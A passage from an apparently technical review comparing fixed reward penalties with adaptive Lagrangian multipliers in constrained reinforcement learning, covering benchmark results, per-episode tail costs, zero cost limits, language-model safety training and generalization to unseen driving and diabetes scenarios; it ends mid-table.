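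Even after this search, the chosen λ* was often too high. Smoothing the cost curve probably contributed. Suppose that five successive values of λ give costs of 300, 100, 4, 3 and 2. The true curve crosses 25 between the second and third values. Averaging each of the middle three costs with its two neighbours gives 135, 36 and 3, so the smoothed curve crosses 25 between the third and fourth values, where the real cost is only 3 or 4. A finer search around the crossing point might have improved the fixed penalty's results, but it would have required even more runs.

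The gradient rescaling also means that the penalty varied during training even though λ was fixed. The penalty per unit of cost, measured in reward, was λβ, where β is the ratio of the reward gradient's length to the cost gradient's and changes during training. Rescaling removes much of the dependence on reward scale, which is one of the main difficulties with fixed penalties, so a constant penalty subtracted directly from the reward might have done worse.

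PID control was also at a disadvantage. Its derivative gain was zero and its proportional and integral gains were both 0.0001. An excess of 100 units therefore added only 0.01 to λ through the proportional term, which is far too little to damp anything. The integral gain plays the same role as the ordinary method's step size, which was 0.035, or 350 times as large.

This probably explains why PID's cost on Goal was 27.47 when the limit was 10. The multiplier λ started at 1 and had to reach about 4.67. With an integral gain of 0.0001, cost must exceed the limit by a total of about 36,700 for λ to rise that far. A run of 35 million steps contains 1,750 batches of 20,000 steps, so if λ changes once per batch, cost has to average about 31 over the whole run for λ to reach the right value. The same gains worked much better on the velocity tasks, where costs in the hundreds move λ faster. The study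 therefore provides little evidence of what well-tuned PID control could achieve.

Scoring only the last 5% of training leaves out violations in the first 33 million steps. It also favours adaptive methods in one respect, because the high and low costs that an oscillating λ produces cancel out in the average.

All these results are for PPO. In a preliminary test on Circle with SAC, using 15 values of λ and five seeds, SAC's frontier had a different shape from PPO's and was worse. A λ* found for one algorithm may therefore not suit another.

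### Why the conclusions changed

The October 2025 version, which covered only the four navigation tasks at a limit of 25, was more favourable to adaptive multipliers. The ordinary update matched the best fixed λ on Circle and Goal and did better on Button and Push. Spoor and colleagues concluded that automatic updates could match and sometimes beat the best fixed value, and attributed this to large differences in how learning progressed. In the March 2026 revision, they concluded that the best method depends on both the task and the limit.

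The starting value of λ may account for part of the change. In October, the adaptive multiplier started at 0.001, so the agent could first learn to earn reward with almost no penalty. A fixed λ* applied the full penalty from the first step, which can stop an agent from learning. In March, the multiplier started at 1, close to λ* on several tasks, which removed most of this advantage. If this explanation is right, a penalty that rises on a preset schedule might have done as well as the October multiplier. But the revision also used much larger networks, and the October settings don't list gradient rescaling, so the cause is uncertain.

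The small experiment in *OSIL* also favoured adaptation. It tested five coefficients between 0.0001 and 0.1, with five seeds each. The adaptive version has its own setting, and the results were sensitive to it.

### A limit of zero can turn the multiplier into a fixed penalty

In a study of heating control, the adaptive multiplier ended up as a very large fixed penalty. Liebeskind, Bhend and colleagues (2026), in *Comfort as a Constraint or as a Cost in Reinforcement Learning*, simulated a house in Brussels with a heat pump and no cooling. The agent sets the heat pump's power every 15 minutes. Its reward falls as energy use rises, and its cost is how many degrees the temperature is outside a comfort range, which is narrower when the family is at home.

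They trained two off-policy algorithms, SAC and DDPG, with twelve fixed penalties from 0.02 to 2 and with one of 100. They also trained a Lagrangian version of each, with a cost limit of 0 and a maximum λ of 100. The averages below cover three two-week test periods and five seeds. One kelvin-hour is one degree outside the range for one hour.

| Method | Energy (kWh/m²) | Violation (kelvin-hours) |
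|---|---|---|
| SAC, penalty 2 | 2.11 | 13.1 |
| SAC, penalty 100 | 3.10 | 3.8 |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 2.81 | 7.5 |
| DDPG, penalty 2 | 2.13 | 14.3 |
| DDPG, penalty 100 | 2.83 | 5.2 |
| DDPG-Lagrangian | 2.76 | 12.7 |

In all ten Lagrangian runs, λ finished at its maximum of 100, and violations remained. With a limit of zero, λ can never fall, because cost can't be below the limit, and it stops rising only if the agent eliminates every violation. No policy could do that here, because some episodes start with the house above the comfort range and the agent has no way to cool it. Every policy therefore has an expected cost above zero, so λ keeps growing until it reaches its maximum. For example, if the estimated cost never fell below 10 and the step size were 0.001, λ would go from 0 to 100 within 10,000 updates.

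Slater's condition, which the zero-gap theorem requires, fails here because no policy has a cost strictly below the limit. No finite λ* exists, so the final weight is the maximum that the designer chose. Liebeskind and colleagues acknowledge that the energy use of the Lagrangian agents depends on this choice. A positive limit would let λ settle, but it would permit some violation.

The Lagrangian agents did not quite match the agents with a fixed penalty of 100. With DDPG, the fixed penalty had less than half the violation for 2.5% more energy. With SAC, it also had fewer violations, but the Lagrangian version used 9% less energy. One likely reason is that λ was below 100 early in training. The tuning criteria may also have contributed. Liebeskind and colleagues ran 128 tuning trials for every algorithm and penalty, which is unusually thorough. They chose the fixed-penalty settings for the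 best weighted sum of energy and violation, but the Lagrangian settings for low energy use, provided the violation was no worse than a conventional controller's. That limit was lenient, since the conventional controller's violation was 59 kelvin-hours in the test periods.

For this house, choosing a reasonable fixed penalty was fairly easy. Energy use changed most between penalties of about 0.05 and 0.4. Raising the penalty from 0.375 to 2 cut violations by a factor of about seven and increased energy use by only 5% to 9%. When the penalty was too small, the best policy was not to heat at all, which led to violations of 2,390 kelvin-hours. Going from a penalty of 2 to the Lagrangian result took an extra 0.13 kWh/m² for each kelvin-hour avoided with SAC and 0.39 with DDPG, compared with at most 0.003 between neighbouring penalties from 0.05 to 0.4.

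### A power budget for underwater vehicles

A limit above zero avoids this problem, and some limits have a natural unit. Wang, Tao and Liu (2026), in *Power-Budgeted Underwater Vehicle Control via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, limited the average power of a simulated vehicle's thrusters, in watts. They tested three vehicles on four tasks, such as holding a position or following a spiral. PPO-Lagrangian used the least power in all twelve combinations, between 14% and 65% less than PPO without an energy term. Its multiplier rose while the vehicle's power was above the limit, then fell and levelled off.

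The study also includes an agent with a fixed weight on energy, but this is not a fixed penalty on the same cost. The agent earns a bonus proportional to e^(−‖a‖), where ‖a‖ is the overall size of the thruster commands. Power depends on the commands differently, because it rises faster than thrust and is higher in reverse. The bonus also gives the agent the least incentive to save energy where it wastes the most. Reducing ‖a‖ from 2.8 to 2.3 adds about 0.04 to the exponential, while a reduction from 0.5 to 0 adds about 0.39.

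The agent with the bonus used more power than ordinary PPO in six of the twelve combinations. Wang and colleagues attribute this partly to the indirect measure and partly to using a single weight for every vehicle and task. They did not try other weights or penalise measured power directly, so the experiment can't show whether a tuned penalty would have matched the multiplier.

The limit did not remove the trade-off between power and performance either. When the tiltrotor vehicle had to hold its position, PPO-Lagrangian cut power by 61%, but its success rate was 56%, against 71% for ordinary PPO. The paper does not list the budgets in watts, so readers cannot check how closely each agent met its limit.

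### Language models with a separate cost model

Developers of language models also choose between a fixed weight and an adaptive one when they train a model to be both helpful and harmless. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) asked people to compare pairs of responses, once for helpfulness and once for harm. They used these judgements to train a reward model to score helpfulness and a cost model to score harm. They then used PPO to train a language model with 7 billion parameters to earn a high reward while keeping its average cost under a limit.

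"Safe RLHF" compared the Lagrangian method with seven fixed weights on cost: 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100. GPT-4 judged each trained model's responses against those of the original model. Weights of 0.5 or less and weights of 5 or more improved either helpfulness or harmlessness at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 balanced the two better, but still improved the model less than the adaptive multiplier did. The range of weights is reasonable, although the best fixed weight might lie between the values tested.

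In *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment*, Du, Kong and Srikant (2025) also found that an adaptive multiplier did better. Their method trains the language model directly on people's comparisons, without a separate reward model. They first trained versions with λ fixed at 1, 2, 3 and 4. The adaptive version started from the finished λ = 2 model and trained for up to another hour, using a cost model to update λ. It clearly beat the model it started from, but they did not give the fixed version the same extra training or the information from the cost model, so the gain may not come from adapting λ.

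*Certifiable Safe RLHF* reports the opposite result. It replaces the Lagrangian method with a fixed penalty on the amount by which average cost exceeds the limit. Human evaluators judged the responses of four models, which combined two training methods with two cost models:

| Cost model | Lagrangian: safe responses | Fixed penalty on the excess: safe responses |
|---|---|---|
| From *Safe RLHF* | 64.0% | 70.3% |
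| New | 75.3% | 93.6% |

The fixed penalty was better with either cost model, and it also increased the share of responses that were both safe and helpful. Its advantage was 6 percentage points with the older cost model and 18 with the new one. With the Lagrangian method, changing the cost model alone added 11 points. The choice of cost model can therefore matter as much as the method used to enforce the limit.

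The fixed penalty still needed tuning. At λ = 30, all the responses in one test were within the safe range, but many were much less helpful. In theory, a large penalty on the excess should do little harm, so the loss of helpfulness suggests that training did not find the best policy for that objective. The right λ depends on the task, according to the paper.

In all three language-model comparisons, the researchers' proposed method won. None of the three tuned both approaches equally thoroughly or reported how much results varied between training runs.

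## After training, does each episode stay under the limit?

Individual episodes often exceed the limit, even when the trained policy meets it on average. Suppose a policy trained with a limit of 25 runs for ten episodes, with costs of 0, 0, 0, 0, 2, 4, 9, 60, 75 and 90. The average is 24, so the policy looks feasible, but three episodes have costs more than twice the limit.

A Lagrangian method updates its multiplier λ using only the average cost per episode, so a policy whose episode costs vary but average 24 changes λ by the same amount as one with a cost of exactly 24 in every episode.

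### Limits on the average, the tail and every step

A designer who cares about single episodes can limit something other than the average. Here is how the ten episodes fare under four kinds of limit:

| What the designer limits | Example of a requirement | Result in the ten episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | The average is at most 25 | 24, met |
| Probability of exceeding a budget | At most 10% of episodes cost more than 25 | 30%, broken |
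| Worst tail | The costliest 10% of episodes average at most 25 | 90, broken |
| Every step | No step is unsafe | Six episodes contain unsafe steps, broken |

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average over the worst few per cent of episodes. Keeping the CVaR of the worst 10% within a budget of 25 also keeps the overall average within 25 and ensures that at most 10% of episodes exceed the budget. Limiting only the probability of exceeding the budget is weaker, because it ignores the size of a violation. If one episode in ten reaches 1,000, a 10% probability limit still holds, although the average is at least 100.

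A limit on average cost per episode slightly restricts the worst episodes. Costs are never negative, so the worst 10% of episodes can average at most ten times the overall average. With a limit of 25, they can average up to 250.

A method that is "safe with high probability" can also exceed the limit in single episodes. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that, with high probability, every policy its method runs during learning meets the limit. That probability accounts for randomness in learning, but the limit is still on cost averaged over possible episodes. Limits on every step don't fit the usual benchmarks well. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) converts the budget d in Safety-Gymnasium into a threshold of d(1 − γ) per step, which is 0.25 for a budget of 25 and γ = 0.99.

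### How bad the worst episodes are

Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, ran finished policies for 100 episodes each, with a limit of 25. These are their results for the level 1 Goal task with the Point robot, averaged over three or four training runs:

| Method | Return | Average cost | Average cost of the worst 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC-Lagrangian | 25.4 | 48 | 116 |
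| TRPO-Lagrangian | 25.7 | 47 | 110 |
| FOCOPS | 25.4 | 52 | 134 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 10.2 | 55 | 229 |
| CPO | 2.9 | 19 | 139 |

Of the five methods, only CPO met the limit on average, and its worst episodes still had costs more than five times the limit. This is the best evidence in the table that a method can meet the limit on average while some episodes far exceed it. Three of the other four methods had about the same average cost as the PPO agent that ignored cost in Ji and colleagues' tests, so their constraints seem to have had little effect. Part of the reason may be that the runs lasted one million steps, a tenth as long as the 2019 runs with Point.

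On the Push task with the Point robot, SAC-Lagrangian had an average cost of 8 per episode, but its worst 10% of episodes averaged 76 and so accounted for about 95% of the total cost. In the highest-cost navigation episodes that Tetteh and Fleming examined, using a different method, cost built up over much of the episode, as it might if the robot got stuck in or near a hazard.

Tails were much shorter on some velocity tasks, which have no changing layouts. SAC-Lagrangian's worst 10% of episodes averaged 6.1 with Ant and 6.8 with Walker. With HalfCheetah, however, both its overall average (308) and the average of its worst 10% (597) exceeded the limit.

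### Letting the agent see its remaining budget

One way to control the cost of each episode is to show the agent how much of its budget remains. *Sauté RL* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) adds z, the remaining fraction of the budget d, to the agent's observation. This fraction starts at 1 and falls at each step by that step's cost divided by d. With a budget of 20 and a cost of 1 per unsafe step, five unsafe steps bring z down to 0.75. Once z is negative, the agent gets a constant penalty at each step instead of its normal reward.

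An ordinary policy chooses actions from the current state alone. If the robot reaches the same spot twice, once after no unsafe steps and once after 19, the policy has to treat the two situations alike. A policy that also takes z as input can drive through a hazard in the first case and around it in the second. In theory, as the penalty grows without bound, the best such policy stays within the budget in every episode with probability one, provided that some policy can.

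Sootla and colleagues tested how much this information helps on a task in which the agent balances a double pendulum with a budget of 40. When they hid z but kept the penalty, the agent left much of the budget unused and did considerably worse at the task, because it could not tell how close it was to the penalty and had to be cautious all the time. Hiding z mattered much less on a single pendulum that always started near the same position, since cost built up similarly in each episode.

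Because the policy takes z as an input, one policy can also work with several budgets. Policies trained with a budget of 60 did about as well at 40 and 80 as policies trained for those budgets, with a few violations. Training on random budgets between 5 and 100 improved compliance.

Their Safety Gym tests used a simplified Goal task. The hazard stays in one place near the goal, the robot starts at a random position, and the episode ends at the goal. These are the costs of single episodes with the Car robot:

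| Method | Mean | 90% of episodes at or below | 99% of episodes at or below |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO, no constraint | 19.88 | 52 | 68 |
| CPO | 16.75 | 53 | 73 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 16.65 | 51 | 64 |
| PID-Lagrangian | 13.72 | 48 | 83 |
| Lagrangian on the worst 1% | 1.02 | 0 | 39 |
| Sauté TRPO | 0.22 | 0 | 0 |

The figures come from training data, not from saved policies. The paper gives a budget of 20 for the Point version of the task and says this matches the average cost of unconstrained TRPO. With Car, that average was 19.88, which suggests the budget was also 20.

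With a budget of 20, the average limit hardly constrained CPO or the Lagrangian methods, because TRPO already met it without any constraint. The table therefore shows how long a tail of high-cost episodes a lenient average limit leaves, but gives little evidence of how these methods behave under a strict one. Sauté TRPO also had some violations that its figures don't show directly. At most about 1% of its episodes had any cost, so those episodes must have averaged about 22 or more, over the budget. Task scores were close, at 2.81 for Sauté TRPO and 2.91 for CPO and both ordinary Lagrangian methods, with standard deviations of about 0.5.

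PID control did not shorten the tail. Its mean was slightly lower than TRPO-Lagrangian's, but its 99% figure was higher. Sootla and colleagues found no significant difference between the two methods, though PID made training somewhat more stable. A steadier λ helps hold the average near the limit, but it doesn't indicate which episodes exceed it.

The Sauté RL paper also tested saved policies separately, with five seeds and 100 episodes per seed. On the Goal tasks, Sauté TRPO exceeded the limit in only a few episodes, while CPO and TRPO-Lagrangian exceeded it regularly. Most Sauté TRPO episodes earned as much reward as TRPO-Lagrangian's, but in a few the policy prioritized safety over the task. On the double pendulum, CPO and TRPO-Lagrangian met the limit on average by favoring reward from some starting positions and safety from others. Some of their episodes looked like those of an unconstrained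 agent.

Sootla and colleagues tuned Sauté TRPO for the Goal comparison but ran CPO and TRPO-Lagrangian with default settings, which gave Sauté TRPO an advantage. They also fixed the hazard's position to avoid layouts that no policy could solve. When Tetteh and Fleming tried four versions of the same idea on the standard Goal task, where layouts change, none of them worked. Return fell towards zero as the constraint tightened, while the worst 10% of episodes still had an average cost of more than about 130. They got the same result with three other approaches, including a multiplier that responds to the worst episodes instead of the average. They ran each setting with only one seed.

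The OQ-SAC paper suggests that the tail of the cost distribution can be controlled only if the agent can reliably produce episodes that are both safe and rewarding. OQ-SAC stayed under the limit in every HalfCheetah episode examined, but in only 7% of episodes on the Button task with the Point robot.

### Asking for no unsafe steps at all

A limit on average cost ensures that every episode stays within it only if the limit is zero. Costs can't be negative, so an average of zero means that no episode has any cost. It is difficult to train an agent to meet this limit.

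*Reinforcement Learning in a Safety-Embedded MDP with Trajectory Optimization* set the limit at zero on Safety Gym's Push tasks. Its own method has the agent choose a nearby target position and leaves a planner to find a path there that avoids the obstacles. The table gives the success rate and average cost of the finished policies:

| Robot and level | CPO | PPO-Lagrangian | TRPO-Lagrangian | Planner |
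|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point, level 1 | 77%, 5.0 | 0%, 8.3 | 8%, 1.4 | 84%, 0 |
| Car, level 1 | 83%, 14.4 | 2%, 2.3 | 11%, 3.6 | 88%, 0 |
| Car, level 2 | 38%, 41.6 | 1%, 54.0 | 0%, 7.3 | 58%, 0.25 |

The Lagrangian agents almost never completed the task and still incurred cost. The researchers attribute this to unstable training. With a limit of zero, λ never falls, so the instability cannot be the usual oscillation. Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025) point out in *SB-TRPO* that results then depend heavily on the starting value of λ. A low value can permit unsafe behaviour, while a high one can make the agent permanently overcautious.

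CPO has a different problem at this limit. Suppose a doorway leads to a room with both a reward and a hazard. The agent could learn to enter and avoid the hazard, but until it does, every visit to the room adds some expected cost. CPO therefore never makes entering more likely, and the agent learns to avoid the doorway instead of the hazard. Wagner and colleagues proved this for a small example with the same structure. On the Circle task with the Car robot, they also found that most of CPO's updates left reward unchanged or lowered it.

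The SB-TRPO method calculates the largest cost reduction one update could achieve and requires only a fixed share of it, 75% in the main experiments. The rest of the update can go towards increasing reward. It was compared with ten other methods on level 2 navigation tasks and two velocity tasks, with a cost limit of zero, five seeds and 20 million steps per run. In the table, the percentage is the share of episodes with no cost, and the second figure is the average return, with unsafe episodes counted as zero.

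| Method | Point, Goal | Car, Goal | Car, Circle | Hopper, velocity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB-TRPO | 68%, 1.6 | 66%, 1.4 | 99%, 7.5 | 100%, 860 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 47%, 1.3 | 45%, 1.2 | 86%, 7.5 | 58%, 510 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 79%, 0.09 | 75%, 0.23 | 81%, 11 | 60%, 72 |
| PID-Lagrangian | 81%, −1.8 | 69%, −0.59 | 91%, 0.96 | 84%, 860 |
| CPO | 86%, −1.3 | 82%, −0.73 | 99%, 0.96 | 100%, 880 |

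On the Goal tasks, the methods with the most episodes free of unsafe steps earned almost no reward or negative reward. SB-TRPO earned more, but about a third of its episodes were unsafe. With Point, it averaged 18 unsafe steps per episode, which is under the customary limit of 25, but its unsafe episodes must have averaged about 56 each. These figures come from the last 50 episodes of training, when the policy still samples its actions randomly, so a separate test using the average action might give somewhat better results.

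### Which checkpoint the designer keeps

Designers usually save copies of the policy, called checkpoints, as it changes during training. If cost is still fluctuating when training ends, the choice of checkpoint can matter as much as the choice of method.

Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Act*, give a striking example. Their agents keep a pendulum upright, balance a pole on a cart or hold a quadrotor in a hover, and earn extra reward for leaving longer gaps between control updates. The Lagrangian version uses DQN, an algorithm that learns the value of each action from a fixed list. A hard violation is a time step in which the tilt exceeds a threshold, 8.6° for the pendulum. The table gives the percentage of time steps in violation, averaged over three seeds with 100 episodes each:

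| Task | Best checkpoint | Final model |
|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 7.95% | 43.49% |
| Cart and pole | 0.00% | 0.26% |
| Quadrotor | 35.40% | 59.35% |

For the final pendulum model, the share of time steps in violation had a standard deviation of 48.55 percentage points across three seeds, which is possible only if one of the three models was in violation for more than 95% of its time steps. The low figures for the cart and pole mean little, because an episode ends as soon as the pole reaches the threshold, and many episodes with the final model ended early.

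"Best" here means the highest average reward per step, not the lowest cost, so a safer checkpoint may have existed. Choosing by reward can even favour unsafe policies. In the invented run whose cost swung between 5 and 45, the checkpoint with the highest return would probably have a cost of 45.

Choosing a checkpoint by its measured cost can also mislead the designer. Suppose twenty checkpoints all have a true average cost of 25, and the designer tests each on thirty episodes. If the costs of single episodes have a standard deviation of 40, the lowest of the twenty measured averages will typically be about 11. The chosen policy looks safe only by luck, so the designer should test it again on fresh episodes. Rare violations take many episodes to find. Even after 100 episodes without a violation, the true violation rate could still be about 3%. One policy's record is also weak evidence about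 another training run with the same settings, given how much costs varied between seeds in Spoor and colleagues' 2026 sweep.

### What the remedies give up

The simplest remedy is to train with a stricter limit than the real one. An average cost of at most 2.5 would keep the worst 10% of episodes within 25, however costs are distributed. On velocity tasks, Tetteh and Fleming found that Lagrangian methods with lower limits met their tail requirement without losing most of their return, but they used only one seed.

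In navigation tasks, a stricter limit can greatly reduce return. When Wagner and colleagues lowered CPO's limit from 15 to 0 on Car's Circle task, the share of clean episodes rose from 54% to 99%, but return from clean episodes fell from 8.3 to 0.96. On the same task, the stricter limit raised TRPO-Lagrangian's share of clean episodes from 44% to 81% and its return from them from 6.8 to 11. On Point's Goal task, it did not increase TRPO-Lagrangian's share of clean episodes.

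Choosing checkpoints by cost requires extra test episodes but no extra training. The designer gives up any extra return the riskier checkpoints earned. Nobody appears to have measured how much return this sacrifices for Lagrangian methods on these benchmarks.

A third option is to override unsafe actions. Haroon and colleagues predict the tilt at the next control update, and if it would pass the threshold, a conventional controller takes over. This did not reduce performance in their tests. On the pendulum, the agent with the override averaged 0.385 seconds between updates, compared with 0.304 for the Lagrangian agent, and the override acted on only 0.37% of decisions. This agent had trained with the override in place, so it could learn to use long gaps without risking a fall.

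The paper lists the override's hard violations as zero "by construction", but its proof supports a weaker claim. The proof shows that, in a simplified linear model, the backup controller does not increase a combined measure of the system's distance from balance. The paper acknowledges that this does not directly keep the tilt below the threshold. The method also needs a known model of the system and a reliable backup controller, and a change in conditions can make the model inaccurate and the controller unreliable.

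The planner in the Push experiments is a similar safeguard, but it takes more computation, averaging 0.083 seconds per decision, nearly 500 times as long as the ordinary policies. It must also be given the obstacles' positions, and it assumes that the obstacles do not move. Wagner and colleagues recommend adding a safeguard at deployment even to their own method.

### Do fixed penalties do better on single episodes?

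There seems to be no clean comparison of reward penalties and Lagrangian methods on this question. In theory, a fixed penalty on all cost has the same weakness as a Lagrange multiplier, since cost affects the penalised score only through its average, however it is spread over episodes.

A penalty that is slightly too large could happen to keep every episode under the limit. In the earlier two-policy example, the best policy under a limit of 25 exceeds that limit in half its episodes, while training with a fixed penalty of 0.2 leads to policy B. If every episode under B has a cost of 10, B never exceeds the limit, though it gets less reward.

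The closest evidence comes from OQ-SAC, which uses a constant λ for each task. On HalfCheetah and Hopper, its worst 10% of episodes stayed within 25 on every seed, while SAC-Lagrangian's averaged 597 and 97. But OQ-SAC also explores differently and trains more often on costly steps, so its constant λ may not explain the difference. Both methods failed on the four navigation tasks, and SAC-Lagrangian's worst episodes had lower costs on three of them. Tetteh and Fleming also tried an adaptive λ in OQ-SAC on the Ant task, with one seed. The worst 10% of episodes averaged 6.1, compared with 0.9 for the constant λ, both well within the limit. But the return was −628, compared with 2,656 for the constant λ.

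The timing of a penalty may matter more than whether it adapts. Sauté RL also uses a constant penalty, but applies it only after an episode has used up its budget. Sootla and colleagues tried six penalties from 0 to 100,000 on the double pendulum, and with each, at least 95% of episodes stayed within the budget of 40.

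## Does compliance hold in environments the agent has not seen?

Policies that keep to a cost limit in training often become less safe when conditions change, as do policies trained with fixed penalties. Li, Peng and colleagues (2020), in *Improving the Generalization of End-to-End Driving through Procedural Generation*, trained driving agents with each method. With both methods, agents trained on only a few roads had low costs on those roads and high costs on new ones. Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026), in *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, tested eight constrained algorithms on simulated diabetes patients. Seven of the eight controlled blood glucose noticeably worse in patients they had not trained on.

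### What the designer deploys

After training, the designer usually keeps only the policy network, which turns sensor readings into actions, and discards the multiplier λ and the cost critic. A policy from Lagrangian training therefore doesn't react if its cost rises above the limit, and neither does a policy trained with a fixed penalty. Any difference between them after deployment has to come from what each method led the network to learn.

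Training also controls only the average cost over the training conditions. Suppose a robot trains on floors of which four fifths are sparse, with a cost of 10 per episode, and the rest are crowded, with a cost of 80. Its average cost is 24, which satisfies a limit of 25. In a building where half the floors are crowded, its average cost would be 45, even if it drove exactly as before.

*Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux, 2025) gives a more extreme example, in which an agent learned to cross a small grid, gaining 50 for reaching the goal and losing 50 for a collision. After training, the researchers put obstacles on four squares across its usual route, and it ran into one. The agent observed only its own coordinates, so its input was the same with or without the obstacles. Neither a larger penalty nor a cost limit in training could have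 prevented the collision.

Safety Gym's robots sense hazards, so they have a better chance of coping with new ones than agents that cannot. How well they cope may depend on how far they stay from hazards. Two policies can violate the constraint equally often in training even though one passes close to every hazard and the other keeps well away from most hazards and cuts through a few. If the wheels begin to slip, violations will probably increase more under the first policy. A fixed penalty that is slightly too large may add a safety margin by accident, but a designer can get a similar margin by setting a stricter limit on violations in a Lagrangian method.

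In *Viability of Future Actions*, a fixed penalty produces a margin by design. The agent must avoid failure and also earns a bonus for acting randomly. Fewer actions are safe near a hazard, so an agent that avoids failure can earn less of the bonus there and prefers to stay where many actions are safe. The paper proves that a large enough constant penalty makes the best policy as close to this cautious one as the designer likes. However, the margin comes from the bonus for randomness, so a Lagrangian method with the same bonus might also produce one. The theorem also applies to a ban on failure, not to a limit that permits 25 unsafe steps.

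### Can λ keep adapting?

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues' policy, described earlier, takes λ as an input and keeps updating it after training. The agent can respond to changed conditions only if something measures cost after deployment. A simulator reports every unsafe step automatically, but a real robot needs a contact sensor or people to report contact.

λ also rises only after cost has exceeded the limit. Suppose a new environment calls for a λ of 3 instead of 2, and the step size is 0.05. By the sum used earlier for training, the agent has to accumulate (3 − 2)/0.05 = 20 units of excess cost before λ gets there. Even then, a higher λ helps only if the policy has learned which actions cause cost in the new environment.

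An ordinary policy does not take λ as an input, so changing λ after training has no effect unless the designer trains the policy further. Kwon and colleagues argue that methods that adapt by learning further often need a lot of interaction and may violate the constraints while they learn. Such trial and error would be unethical with diabetes patients.

### How different is the new environment?

The mildest change is a new layout from the same random generator, as in Safety Gym's ordinary tests. Ray and colleagues did not reserve layouts for testing, although their software makes this easy. Doing so would probably make little difference, because every training episode already uses a new layout.

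Denser hazards, altered dynamics and faulty sensors are harder to handle. If a robot passes hazards at a distance of 10 centimetres and a worn sensor's readings are off by 20 centimetres, the robot will sometimes drive into them. The diabetes simulator adds noise to its glucose readings during both training and evaluation, so the study does not test what happens when a sensor gets worse after training.

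The designer may also want to change the cost limit. An ordinary policy cannot adjust to a new one, because the limit is not among its inputs. Sauté RL's policies, which take their remaining budget as an input, worked fairly well with budgets somewhat above or below the one used in training.

Ray and colleagues proposed two transfer tests in 2019, both of which let the agent keep learning in the new environment. The first measures how quickly the agent adapts when the safety requirements change but the task stays the same, as when it moves from level 1 of a Safety Gym task to level 2. The second changes the task under the same safety requirements. While learning to earn the new reward, the agent's network may lose what it learned about hazards, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. The second test would also directly test their conjecture that rules about what not to do carry over between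 tasks.

Safety Gym nearly provides the second test. Hazard zones are the only source of cost in the level 1 versions of both Goal and Push, so a researcher could train an agent on one and move it to the other. A fixed penalty tuned for one task can be far too small for another. In Spoor and colleagues' experiments, Button needed a fixed λ about six times as large as Push did. A Lagrangian method would adjust λ to the new task by itself, but the agent would probably exceed the limit while λ was rising.

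The driving, diabetes and robot experiments described below all freeze the policy before moving it to a new environment and keep the task the same, so they do not run either test in full.

### Fixed penalties and Lagrangian training on new roads

The 2020 driving study directly compares the two methods under the same change of environment. Its simulator, PGDrive, randomly assembles roads from seven types of block, such as curves, ramps and roundabouts. Li and colleagues scattered obstacles among the traffic and let the car drive on after a crash, with each crash adding a cost of 1. They trained PPO with either a fixed penalty for crashes or a Lagrangian method with a cost limit of 3. They varied the number of training scenes, repeated each run five times and tested the policies on unseen scenes.

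Agents trained on few scenes had a low cost in training but a high cost in testing, whether they used a fixed penalty or a Lagrangian constraint. Adding training scenes lowered the test cost for both methods. The Lagrangian agents' test cost was about half that of the fixed-penalty agents.

That difference does not show that Lagrangian training carries over better. Suppose one agent's cost rises from 4 on familiar roads to 12 on new ones, while another's rises from 2 to 6. The second agent's cost is half the first's on both kinds of road, and both costs have tripled. The study tested only one penalty size and did not match the two methods on training cost. A larger penalty might have achieved the same reduction.

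*MetaDrive* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2021) reports a broader comparison on a successor to the same simulator. It covers CPO, as well as PPO and SAC, each with a fixed penalty and with a Lagrangian method. The cost limit was 1, each run lasted 500,000 steps with five seeds per method, and the evaluation included unseen maps. SAC with a fixed penalty drove best but had many violations, including a peak in cost during training. SAC-Lagrangian, which used PID control to steady the multiplier λ, had a lower cumulative cost. The fixed penalty was again a single value, with the cost subtracted from the reward.

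A car that seldom completes its route may meet fewer obstacles, so its cost on new roads also has to be considered alongside how far it gets. *Safe Driving via Expert Guided Policy Optimization* (2021) used 100 MetaDrive scenes for training and 50 for testing. In its tests, the average cost per episode was 2.21 for SAC-Lagrangian, 1.71 for CPO and 1.03 for PPO-Lagrangian. SAC-Lagrangian also reached its destination most often, 65% of the time, compared with 43% for PPO-Lagrangian and 21% for CPO.

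In the 2021 study, agents trained on more synthetic maps did better on unseen synthetic maps, but no better on 100 road scenes recorded by the self-driving company Waymo. Replacing some of the synthetic training maps with recorded ones raised the success rate on the Waymo scenes. In the 2020 study, agents trained in traffic of varying density coped better with traffic heavier than any they had met in training. These results suggest that training conditions need to vary in the same ways that deployment conditions will, but they are only indirect evidence about compliance because the agents had no cost limit.

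### Eight algorithms and unseen patients

The diabetes study has the most detailed results on constrained algorithms. Every five minutes, the agent recommends a dose of insulin, a meal, both or neither. It observes a noisy glucose reading and its trend, the insulin and carbohydrate still being absorbed, and the timing of meals and doses, but not how sensitive the patient is to insulin. If the same dose lowers one patient's glucose by 40 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL) and another's by 80, a policy trained on the first patient may give the second far too much insulin.

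Kwon and colleagues simulated children, adolescents and adults with each of three conditions: type 1 diabetes with an insulin pump, type 2 with a pump and type 2 without one. For each of the nine resulting groups, they trained a separate policy on one patient, for five million steps with three seeds, then tested it on the group's other nine patients without further training. Training episodes lasted one day and had a cost limit of 100, while evaluations lasted seven days.

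The table gives averages over all the groups. Time in range is the share of time that glucose stays between 70 and 180 mg/dL. The risk index is zero at about 112 mg/dL, reaches about 8 at either end of that range and rises steeply outside it. For example, it is about 18 at 54 mg/dL.

| Algorithm | Time in range, training patient | Time in range, unseen patients | Risk index, training patient | Risk index, unseen patients |
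|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 85.3% | 75.2% | 4.1 | 6.2 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 82.8% | 74.4% | 4.8 | 6.6 |
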